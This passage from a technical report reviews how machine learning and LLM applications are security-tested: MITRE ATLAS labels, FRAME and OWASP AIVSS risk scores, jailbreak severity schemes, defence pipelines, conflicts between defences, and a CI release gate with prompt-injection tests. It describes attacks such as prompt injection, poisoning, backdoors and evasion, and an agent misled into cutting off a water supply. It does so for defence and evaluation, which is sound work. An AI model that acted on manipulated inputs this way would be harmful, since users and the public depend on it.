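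Two organisations can also use the same label for very different tests. One might run twenty fixed prompts and the other an adaptive attacker like Deep and colleagues', and both would file their results under AML.T0051.001. The bank and the supplier would have to exchange the attack prompts or the attacking program before they could explain the gap between 2 and 30.

Some organisations already use ATLAS in their daily work. Expel labels its security alerts with it, and OpenClaw's draft threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, uses it as a framework. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), found that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. Wilson (2025) comes closest to the 2020 proposal in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, a research paper from the SANS training institute. Wilson starts from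 one ATLAS mitigation, guidelines that steer a model towards the desired output, and argues that automated tests during the build stage can measure how well the guidelines resist prompt injection. But each of these uses is within one organisation or project, and the exchange of labelled results between a buyer and a supplier is still mostly an idea.

### What ATLAS leaves to the team

ATLAS does not estimate how likely an attack is against a given company, which risk scoring methods try to do. It also does not set a pass mark for tests. The bank can learn from ATLAS that indirect prompt injection is worth testing for, but it has to decide for itself whether 2 successful attacks in 500 attempts should block a release.

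Coverage of ATLAS techniques is easy to misjudge. A team could write one test for each of the 101 techniques, mark the whole matrix as covered and still have a system that is easy to attack, because one test of prompt injection reveals little about how the system handles the thousands of other ways to word one. MITRE has seen this problem with ATT&CK, and there is no obvious reason why ATLAS would be different. One of MITRE's case studies examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show how deep or how good the detection is. Another, based on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well a defence is implemented.

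The catalogue also can't include attacks that nobody discloses. A bank that lost money to a manipulated model may prefer to keep quiet, and the anonymous channel helps only if such victims use it.

MITRE's main response is to turn entries into attacks that a team can run, which it calls emulation. In early 2023 it released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, that added ATLAS techniques to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers (MITRE, 2023). Secure AI has since produced playbooks, which are scripts that carry out an attack step by step. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. They use Ansible, a common automation tool, and let the team choose which model to attack. A CI pipeline could run such a script whenever the chatbot's model or instructions change, which is much closer to what Gupta and Galinkin wanted than a web page about prompt injection.

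In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter wrote that the public release of this code and new plugins for Caldera were still planned. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, promises other additions that year, including simulated environments for testing and guidance on which data would reveal an attack in progress. For now, a team that wants to test an attack outside those first chatbot scenarios, such as a poisoned skill, may have to write its own version from the case study.

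## FRAME and the problem of scoring risk

ATLAS lists attacks, but a team with limited time for testing also needs to know which ones matter most for its own system. Gupta and Galinkin wanted a risk score for this purpose that combines how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that takes a description of a machine learning system and returns a ranked list of attacks, each scored from 0 to 10.

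### From a questionnaire to a ranked list

People who know the system answer 33 questions about it. They first choose one attacker, such as an employee or a customer, because many answers depend on who is attacking. Eleven questions cover the harm that different outcomes would cause, from one wrong output to a leak of the training data. Eighteen cover conditions that help or hinder an attack, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data. The last four are about the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so the people answering don't need to be experts in attacks on models.

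FRAME covers just under 80 attacks. Most are variants of evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model theft and the recovery of training data, and a few use inputs designed to slow the model down. The list leaves out prompt injection and jailbreaks, although the questionnaire includes "LLM" as a task type. FRAME therefore suits the bank's fraud model much better than its email assistant.

Each risk score depends on feasibility, past success and impact, all measured from 0 to 1. For feasibility, FRAME multiplies the scores for the conditions an attack needs, so an attack that needs five conditions usually scores lower than one that needs two. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

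FRAME measures an attack's past success using results that GPT-4o extracted from research papers published since 2010. If no record closely matches the system, FRAME loosens the search step by step and gives closer matches more weight. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the estimates for text models are based on less evidence. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work.

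Impact comes from the questions about harm, and rises with both the number of harms and their severity. FRAME calculates likelihood separately for digital attacks and physical ones (such as a sticker on a road sign), then combines them:

likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital feasibility × digital success rate) × (1 − physical feasibility × physical success rate)

impact = 1 − the product of (1 − severity) for each harm

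risk score = 10 × likelihood × impact

The paper's formula for impact appears to lack an initial "1 −". Without it, a more harmful attack would get a lower score, which contradicts the paper's explanation. Separate rules set the score to zero when an attack is impossible, for instance because it needs the model's confidence scores but the attacker sees only its decisions.

### Ranking the attacks on a review model

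One of the six systems in the study sets the order in which an online shop displays product reviews. The chosen attacker can pose as a buyer to post reviews. FRAME gives its highest score, 5.984, to evasion by trial and error, in which the attacker posts variations of a review, watches where each one appears, and keeps the changes that move it up the page. The second-highest score, 5.593, goes to evasion using a substitute model that the attacker trains on public reviews.

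The shop's answers are confidential, so outsiders can't recompute these scores, but they can work backwards from them. Trial-and-error evasion also scored highest for an email filter and an image-ranking model, at 7.48 each, and the shop's 5.984 is exactly 80% of that. Most likely, the attack had a feasibility of 1 and a success rate of 74.8% in all three systems, while the shop rated the harm at 0.8 and the other two rated it at 1. The shop's score would then be 10 × (1 × 0.748) × 0.8 = 5.984. If that is right, the success rates are less tailored to each system than they look, because the same rate covers reviews, emails and photographs, which are manipulated in very different ways.

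### What the six validations can support

All the developers and researchers who worked closely with the six systems broadly agreed that FRAME had found the main risks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then reviewed the results. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, with ratings for individual systems between 8 and 10. Their ratings for the top five attacks on each system averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance.

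This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and they answered as a group, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed independently. A better test would have each expert rank the attacks alone before seeing FRAME's ranking. Nobody attacked the six systems to test whether high-scoring attacks succeeded more often than low-scoring ones. The experts did find one gap in the questionnaire. It ignores how many attempts an attacker can make before monitoring detects them, which matters a great deal for attacks that rely on trial and error.

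### Risks in the design

FRAME starts from known attacks on models, while an architectural risk analysis starts from the parts of a system and their connections, ideally before anyone builds it. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identifies 78 risks. Its top ten includes overfitting and poor reproducibility as well as deliberate attacks, because McGraw and colleagues don't think an unreliable system can be secure.

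The tenth item on their list is output integrity, where an attacker gets between the model and whatever acts on its answers. Suppose the bank's fraud model correctly flags a stolen card and sends "block" to the payment system, but an attacker who can alter messages on that connection changes the word to "allow". No test of the finished model would find this weakness, because the model gave the right answer. The bank would find it by drawing the connection on a diagram and asking who can write to it.

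The review also covers feedback loops, in which a model's output later becomes its input. McGraw and colleagues mention a rumour that Google Translate once learned from web pages it had translated itself. Tests might show that the translations were getting worse, but somebody would have to trace the data to find out why.

A review like this takes skilled people and can't be done for every code change, though a team could repeat it whenever a component or connection changes. It also produces no score. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) turns a similar set of design questions into numbers. Assessors rate how well an organisation has protected its data, its models and the systems around them. The framework weights these ratings by the importance of the task and the assets, and produces separate scores for confidentiality, integrity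 and availability.

These scores measure the strength of defences by adding up weighted ratings, which can hide a gap. Three equally important controls rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0 average 0.6, even though an attacker may only need to exploit the absence of the third. FRAME multiplies instead, so one mistaken "not possible" in the questionnaire can remove a real attack from the list.

### Why ordinary software scores fit badly

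For conventional software, security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which also rates flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack is complex, whether it needs an account or an action by a user, and how badly it would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a tampered library that runs hostile code when an AI agent starts. This flaw scores 9.3, which is Critical (9.0 or above), because the attacker needs no account and gains control of the whole machine.

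This works because a software flaw is usually a fixed property of one version of a program. If version 2.3 has the flaw and version 2.4 doesn't, users know to upgrade.

Weaknesses in models are probabilistic. Breier and colleagues point out that even a sound model makes some mistakes, so an attack might add more without anyone noticing. CVSS rates how complex an attack is but not how often it works, so a jailbreak that succeeds 2% of the time could get the same score as one that succeeds 90% of the time.

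The harm also depends heavily on how the system is deployed. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. CVSS has optional adjustments for an organisation's circumstances, but its creators did not design them for a program that chooses its own next step.

Finally, there is often no patched version that removes the vulnerability. Retraining a model to resist an attack usually makes the attack less successful without stopping it altogether.

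### OWASP's version for AI agents

OWASP is adapting CVSS into an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that covers agents. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft, with version 1.0 due in 2026. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The focus on agents matches a change in OWASP's separate list of risks for language model applications. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power than it needs, rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

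AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and raises it based on what the agent can do. Assessors assign 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors, including autonomy, tool access and long-term memory.

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

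In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The CVSS score is 6.9 (Medium) and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26, which brings the score to 9.2 (Critical). When the uplift is large, OWASP advises restricting the agent, since patching the underlying flaw would change little.

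The formula compresses scores into a narrow range. The first eight worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of them are Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the scores don't rank those seven. The examples all assume weak defences, and scores for real systems would probably vary more. OWASP is also working on a decision tree that would produce a recommended action instead of a score.

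### Comparing scores from different teams

Teams that disagree only about the water treatment agent's defences can give it different severity ratings. The agent scores 9.2 (Critical) if a team considers its defences weak, 7.6 (High) if partial and 6.1 (Medium) if strong. OWASP helps by reserving "strong" for validated defences, but it describes the 0.67 as provisional until organisations report how well their defences work.

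Even OWASP's examples apply the factors loosely. In one, an agent that reads from a poisoned database gets the full mark for self-modification, although that mark is meant only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code.

FRAME can rank the attacks on one system, but its scores can't show that one system is safer than another, or safer than it was last year, because it rescales the feasibilities of each system's attacks to run from 0 to 1. For example, feasibilities of 0.4, 0.04 and 0.004 become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the bank tightens access and halves all three, the rescaled values and the risk scores don't change. Shapira and colleagues also did not have two teams answer the questionnaire separately for the same system, which would have shown how much the answers vary.

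Several schemes now exist for scoring jailbreaks, including an early draft published by Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading them by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to the number of models and vendors affected. A jailbreak that gets dangerous help from a single model could therefore score high on capability but low on reach. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of findings from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Comparing measured attack rates would remove some of this judgement, but only if both teams ran the same test.

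### One changed assumption

Shapira and colleagues also rescored the review model as if the shop had retrained it on examples of evasion. They multiplied the two evasion scores by 30%, the success rate they took from research on such retraining. The last column below shows the same calculation with 50%.

| Attack on the review model | Original score | After retraining, at 30% | After retraining, at 50% |
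|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 (1st) | 1.795 (4th) | 2.992 (1st) |
| Evasion using a substitute model | 5.593 (2nd) | 1.678 (5th) | 2.797 (3rd) |
| Slowing the system, guided by its delays | 2.849 (3rd) | 2.849 (1st) | 2.849 (2nd) |
| Slowing the system, using a substitute model | 2.737 (4th) | 2.737 (2nd) | 2.737 (4th) |
| Copying the model | 2.682 (5th) | 2.682 (3rd) | 2.682 (5th) |

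If trial-and-error evasion succeeds 30% of the time after retraining, the shop should turn its attention to attacks that slow the system down. Evasion remains the biggest risk if the rate is 50%, and the ranking changes at about 48%. An estimate drawn from a few papers on other models could easily be wrong by enough to change the result. Multiplying the original score by the new success rate probably also overstates the benefit of retraining, because that score already includes a success rate. Replacing the inferred 74.8% with 30% gives evasion a score of 2.4 instead of 1.795, although it still ranks fourth.

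Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard way to describe the severity of a security problem nobody can fully solve, so that they can decide what to deal with first. The table supports a modest version of this argument. An engineer who says from experience that evasion is no longer the main worry may be making the same assumption about retraining, but colleagues cannot check it. With a documented ranking, they can find the 30% figure, ask which papers it came from and try 50% instead.

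That is a good reason for a team to use scores to decide what to test first, and to keep the inputs with the result, but not to let the score decide a release. A gate that rejected any system scoring above 2.9 would let the review model through at 30% and block it at 50%.

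## SecMLOps and Landseer, two attempts to put defences into the pipeline

A ranked list of attacks helps a team decide where to start, but the team still has to find defences and fit them into its workflow. Two research projects from 2026 aim to help with this. SecMLOps, from January, is a plan for security work throughout a model's life. Landseer, from May, is software that takes defences from published research and tries to turn them into working pipeline components.

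### Eight roles and four stages

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides security work into people, technology, processes, and governance and compliance. The people fill eight roles, seven of which are ordinary jobs with added security duties: business stakeholder, solution architect, data scientist, data engineer, software engineer, DevOps engineer and MLOps engineer. The eighth, the SecMLOps engineer, runs security tests, monitors the live system and leads the response to incidents.

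| Stage | Who leads | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Business stakeholder, solution architect | List what needs protecting, trace where the data came from, build a threat model |
| Design | Solution architect | Choose the model, data sources and technology to fit the security policy |
| Development | Data scientists and engineers | Restrict access to training, protect personal records, limit what validation results reveal |
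| Deployment | MLOps and SecMLOps engineers | Attack the model before release, screen live inputs, monitor for drift, be ready to roll back |

An example policy adds rules that a pipeline could enforce. Each model needs a signed record of its data and training settings, and each new version needs approval from both a data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer. Before release, a model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under two named attacks.

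### Attacking a pedestrian detector

The use case is a system that finds pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 2,975 images from German cities and tested it on 500 more. They tried three attacks:

- **Poisoning** alters about 10% of the training labels, so that the model learns to see trees or streetlights as pedestrians.
- **FGSM** (the fast gradient sign method) changes an image slightly, in one step, in the direction that most increases the model's error.
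- **DeepFool** makes a series of tiny changes until the model gets the answer wrong.

They combined four defences against these attacks. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned examples. Early stopping ends training once results on held-back data stop improving. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set, and distillation passes what one model has learned to another.

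The table shows the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine permitted rates of false alarms.

| Attack | Clearly visible, no defence | Clearly visible, all four defences | Partly hidden, no defence | Partly hidden, all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
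| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

The defences help a great deal under attack but make the model 1.5 percentage points worse when there is no attack. The policy doesn't define "performance", so it is unclear whether the defended model passes the 80% rule. If performance means the share of clearly visible pedestrians found, the model passes. It finds about 85% under FGSM, which is 94% of the 90% that the undefended model finds on clean images. A rule based on misses seems better for a car and would probably reject the model, because misses rise from 9.9% to 14.9%, an increase of half.

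Early stopping and adversarial training provided much of the protection. Together they sometimes matched or beat the full set of four defences, but the full set did better in the hardest test, which used all three attacks at full strength. In that test, the system missed about 40% of pedestrians with all four defences and more than 55% with only those two.

The attacks were fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues generated their training examples with PGD, which is roughly FGSM repeated many times and is usually harder to resist, but they did not test the finished model against PGD. No attacker adapted to the defences, unlike the one Deep and colleagues built.

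The experiment also tests four defences, not the SecMLOps framework around them. Zhang and colleagues partly credit continuous monitoring for the results, but the comparison did not include monitoring. A team with no SecMLOps engineer and no written policy could have applied the same four techniques and got the same results.

### The price of protection

On a powerful data-centre chip, average processing time rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image, cutting the rate from about 25 images a second to 21. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to adversarial training, which is odd because adversarial training changes a model's weights without adding calculations. The input checks take 5 to 8 milliseconds and could account for nearly all of the delay. Monitoring used another 2.3 GB of memory and 12–15% more processor time. Compressing the protected model recovered much of the speed.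 The compressed model kept 94% of its robustness and ran 8% slower than the unprotected version.

Training also took longer. The undefended model converged after 290 passes through the data, compared with 320 for mild adversarial training and 450 for a stronger version. The extra work is greater than these counts suggest, because each pass of adversarial training also includes generating the attacked images. Without an attack, the miss rates of the three models in this experiment were 11.3%, 16.35% and 23.65% respectively. The mild version raised the miss rate by about 5 points, but the main table shows an increase of 1.5 points for the same strength of adversarial training. A team should measure the increase on its own model before relying on the lower figure.

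Zhang and colleagues don't estimate what any of this would cost or how much staff time the eight roles would need. They accept that small teams may have to merge roles, which weakens the separation of duties.

### Whether published defences still run

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, started from 35 published techniques. Most protect against evasion, poisoning, privacy leaks or model theft, and the rest deal with fairness or with explaining a model's decisions. Landseer's onboarding process asks four questions about each one:

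1. **Does it run?** The researchers recreate the original setup as closely as they can and allow small repairs, such as updating an old library.
2. **Does it reproduce its published results?** They accept a difference of up to 3%.
3. **Where does it belong?** It may act before training, during training, after training or in deployment.
4. **What does it need, and what does it produce?** A tool that acts before training, for instance, should take in a dataset and return one.

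One tool that looks for suspicious training examples didn't fit at first because it output a list of 0s and 1s, and the next stage needed a dataset. The researchers added a step that deletes every example marked 1. A tool that produces only a final score can't be adapted this way, because it gives the next stage nothing to work on. Each tool that passes goes into its own container so that one defence's outdated libraries don't clash with another's.

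Of the 35, 11 had no public code, four worked only on tabular data and six would not run. That left 14 (40%), of which 11 were used in the experiments. The four tabular tools all address fairness and were excluded only because Landseer tests images, so they might suit the bank's fraud model.

The paper's list of individual tools attributes only two of the six failures to bugs that nobody could fix, although its summary gives that as the cause. Others had outdated dependencies, missing files or too little documentation, and one gave poor accuracy on new data. (The list has 37 entries rather than 35, so the totals are approximate.) The criteria for passing were looser than the second question implies. Two tools, one for adversarial training and one for privacy, did not reproduce their published results but passed because they behaved consistently in a new setting.

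These are well-known techniques from leading conferences, yet a team that picked one from the literature would have had less than an even chance of getting it to work. To build up good practice, Gupta and Galinkin's community will need to keep old research code working. Landseer's containers help because once one person has repaired the code, everyone can use the repaired version.

### Pairs that help and pairs that interfere

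Sharma and colleagues ran more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They call a change of 2–5% in a defence's results moderate and anything larger severe.

Removing suspicious examples before training worked well with adversarial training, and each defence improved by more than 5% when the other was present. Watermarking before training interfered with adversarial training. This kind of watermark is a deliberate backdoor. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to certain marked images, and can later test a suspected copy with those images. Adversarial training tends to suppress the odd answers, so the owner can no longer use them to prove that the model was copied.

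In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) treat this as one of two general causes of conflict. Either a later defence removes a weakness that an earlier one relies on, or it overwrites the earlier one's changes. They used these causes to develop a method for predicting conflicts without running anything, and it scored 86% on 30 new combinations. A simpler rule, that defences don't conflict if they act at different stages, scored 36%, while guessing would score about 50%. Spreading defences across the lifecycle, as SecMLOps does, therefore doesn't protect against conflict.

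The timing of defences still matters. Adversarial training works well with a filter that removes suspicious data before training, but conflicts with a tool that prunes backdoors from the model afterwards. If a team plans to filter its data, add a watermark and then use adversarial training, it should filter before adding the watermark.

Landseer's results matched at least one earlier study on 13 of the 15 pairs it rechecked and contradicted earlier work on three. One pair counts in both totals because earlier studies disagreed about it. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 models and counted a watermark as damaged only if its detection rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. By that threshold, a fall from 95% to 80% is not a conflict,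 though Landseer would class it as severe interference.

Landseer's smaller effects should be treated with caution because it reports results in bands, without exact figures or margins of error. Sharma and colleagues accept a 3% difference as normal variation between runs when they check a single tool, yet count a 2% difference as interference when they combine two. In one combination of five defences, adding a tool that only explains the model's decisions appeared to improve the model's resistance to evasion by more than 5%. Explaining decisions doesn't change the model, so the improvement more likely came from chance or a quirk of the comparison.

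### Conflicts in language models

Neither project tested a language model, though Zhang and colleagues discuss how their framework might extend to one. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of defences on six open language models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with one defence and then another, choosing from two for safety, two for privacy and two for fairness. In 57 of 144 ordered combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first.

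One of the privacy defences makes a model forget selected data. On the smallest Llama model, its effect depended on which safety defence came before it:

| Safety defence applied first | Harmful answers after the safety defence | Harmful answers after adding the privacy defence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, which trains the model to prefer safe answers | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| CAT, a form of adversarial training | 29.5% | 25.9% |

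The increase in the first row undid about 23% of what DPO had achieved.

Meng and colleagues ran each combination once and counted any weakening, however slight, as a conflict. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence undid less than 5% of the first one's benefit, which could easily be noise. But when CAT followed a fairness defence, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in all 12 cases, across all six models, which is much too regular to be noise. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such side effects, also cites earlier findings that adversarial training can make a model less fair and less private.

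A gate that tested only the newest defence would have missed all 57 conflicts, because in each one, by definition, the newest defence worked. Whenever a team adds a defence, the pipeline therefore has to repeat the tests for every earlier one. Landseer would reduce this work because it stores the result of each step and reuses it until something upstream changes. Adding an output filter, for example, wouldn't require the team to retrain the model.

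### Using the plan with the tools

SecMLOps is a guide to where checks should go, and Landseer measures whether existing tools can go there. Together, they suggest that two defences in SecMLOps may interfere with each other. SecMLOps calls for differential privacy during development, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one record, and its use case also includes adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two together, so their pedestrian experiment could not reveal this problem. Sharma and colleagues tested three pairings of differential privacy with defences against evasion, and the defences interfered with each other in all three. Their privacy setting was very weak, with an epsilon of 50 (lower is stricter) compared with Szyller and Asokan's 3, and a stricter setting might well cause more interference.

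A team following the plan would need to find this out before release, and neither project has shown that it would. The researchers report no trial by an outside organisation, so nobody knows whether the eight roles suit a real company or whether an ordinary engineer could add a tool to Landseer in an afternoon. Landseer's threat model also excludes malicious research code, although the tool's purpose is to run code from other people's repositories.

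Many teams can't use most of these defences because they rely on someone else's closed model, as do most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed. They can't filter the model's training data or retrain it against attacks, but they can screen inputs and outputs, limit what the system may do, and test the whole application before each release.

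## A release gate for a language model application and the number of tests it needs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a team that tested its whole application this way. The application is a marketing assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only people inside the company used it at the time. Whenever someone merged a change into the main code, the pipeline sent the new build a bank of test questions and scored the answers. It then followed a fixed rule to promote the build, hold it for an engineer to examine, or roll it back. This is close to the green box that Gupta and Galinkin had in mind.

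### Five measures and one rule

| Measure | What it counts | Needed for promotion | Critical line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed with a useful answer and no detected problem | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | Multi-turn research tests in which the assistant kept track of the conversation | At least 90% | 63% | 100% in every run |
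| Latency | Response time that 95% of answers stay within | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety | Attacks and out-of-bounds requests handled properly | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers that cite a source when the question calls for one | At least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds. It rolls back a build if any measure falls below the critical line, which is 70% of that measure's threshold, and holds any other build. An evidence score of 70% would lead to a hold, and a score of 50% to a rollback.

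Using a 70% threshold for every measure is simple, but it means the gate would hold a build only if it failed three in ten safety tests. The rule also doesn't work for latency, where lower is better. As written, the published pseudocode rolls back any build that answers in under 10.5 seconds and promotes one that takes a minute. The real gate can't have worked this way, because it promoted builds that answered in 8 seconds, but a team that copies the pseudocode will have to fix it.

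Maiorano set the thresholds partly from the system's earlier performance. Task success had been 92–95%, for example, so a threshold of 80% left room for harder tests. Thresholds set this way can detect that something has broken, but they don't reflect how much harm a failure would do.

The main test bank grew from 59 scenarios to 133 over four weeks and more than 20 releases. It included ordinary requests, multi-step tasks, questions about features that don't exist, and attacks such as prompt injection. Task success declined slightly as the bank grew, which Maiorano attributes to the harder tests. That is plausible, but the application was also changing. Running the original 59 tests on every build would have separated the two effects.

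The median run took about seven minutes. Each extra test added roughly six seconds, because the tests ran one after another.

### What the gate caught

Of the 38 runs, the first two ended in rollback and the other 36 in promotion. Both rolled-back builds scored 97% on safety and had 50% evidence coverage. The gate never held a build, so the study provides no evidence of how well holding works.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Removing evidence coverage would have led the gate to promote all 38 builds, while removing safety would have changed no decisions. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the main measure that distinguished severe failures from other builds, but the argument is circular. A build counted as a severe failure because the full gate had rejected it, so the comparison shows only which measure triggered the rule.

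That measure may be based on few tests, since its later scores of 86% and 90% match 6 out of 7 and 9 out of 10. It also checks only that an answer contains a citation, not that the source supports the claim.

The safety score did not change between builds at any size of test bank. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and 96% in all eight runs with 106. The guardrails may have been stable, or the same few tests may have failed each time. Either way, the study does not show that this gate would detect a loss of security. The team could test this by switching off a guardrail in a copy of the application and running the gate on it.

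This is one author's study of one application, using tests the team wrote itself. Its most useful result for other teams may be the running time of seven minutes, which is short enough to test every merge.

Maiorano also had two people and a language model acting as a judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rate 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of the answers and passed 40. The model judge agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the two people, kappa with the gate was 0.17 and 0.00.

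Of the 20 failures, sixteen answers were too slow and four had routing or measurement errors, none of which a reader can see in the text. The 40 passes are more of a concern, because the judge rejected nine of them for problems such as invented features, cut-off answers and replies in the wrong language. The judge isn't a reliable standard either, since its kappa with the two people was 0.44 and 0.15, and theirs with each other was only 0.36. Still, a team that relied on the task success score alone might well overestimate its answers.

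### What a pass shows

Suppose a test bank has 20 safety tests and a build passes 19, just meeting the gate's 95% threshold. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. The lower limit is about 75% because a build with that true pass rate would still pass at least 19 of 20 tests about 2.5% of the time.

The textbook formula, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, gives 85% to 105% for the same result. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the build is certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results, which gives 76% to 99% for the first result.

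With so few tests, the gate will often be wrong. A build with a true failure rate of 10% has a 39% chance of passing at least 19 of 20 tests, while a build with a true failure rate of 3% has a 12% chance of passing fewer than 19. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few runs to decide. Maiorano's hold could serve this purpose if the rule used the interval as well as the score.

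A perfect result is easier to interpret. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of 59 passes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 straight passes show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the equivalent numbers as 299 passes for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At six seconds a test, 2,995 tests would take about five hours. An assistant that passes them all and handles 100,000 emails a month could still mishandle nearly 100 of those emails.

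Even if every test passes, the results can't show that the failure rate is zero, however many tests are run. The exact interval also can't show that the rate is above zero until a test fails, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises for rare harmful outputs.

These calculations treat the tests as independent, but many test banks contain paraphrases of the same prompt or repeat each prompt several times. A rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If a team runs 100 prompts five times each and the correlation is 0.5, its 500 answers count as about 167 independent ones.

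Kaur also offers a way to choose the pass mark. A team first estimates how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, the team should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Suppose "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate, "acceptable" means 0.5%, and the two seem equally likely before testing. Each test without a failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, so it takes 915 such tests in a row to bring them below 1 to 100. Someone still has to choose the 100, but the method puts that choice on record.

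### Using the same tests again

The figure of 59 applies to one build tested once, but Maiorano's gate ran 38 times, and the team used the failures to decide what to work on next. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculate how many tests are needed when a gate is used repeatedly.

ease.ml/ci extends the configuration file of Travis, a continuous integration service. A team writes a condition, such as "the new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one". The team also chooses a margin of error, a confidence level and the number of versions it expects to test. The system calculates how many labelled examples the team must supply and alerts the team when they need replacing.

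The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value. With n independent tests, the chance that the measured pass rate is too high by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²). If the team accepts a chance d of such an error, it sets exp(−2ne²) equal to d and solves for n:

n = ln(1/d) ÷ (2e²)

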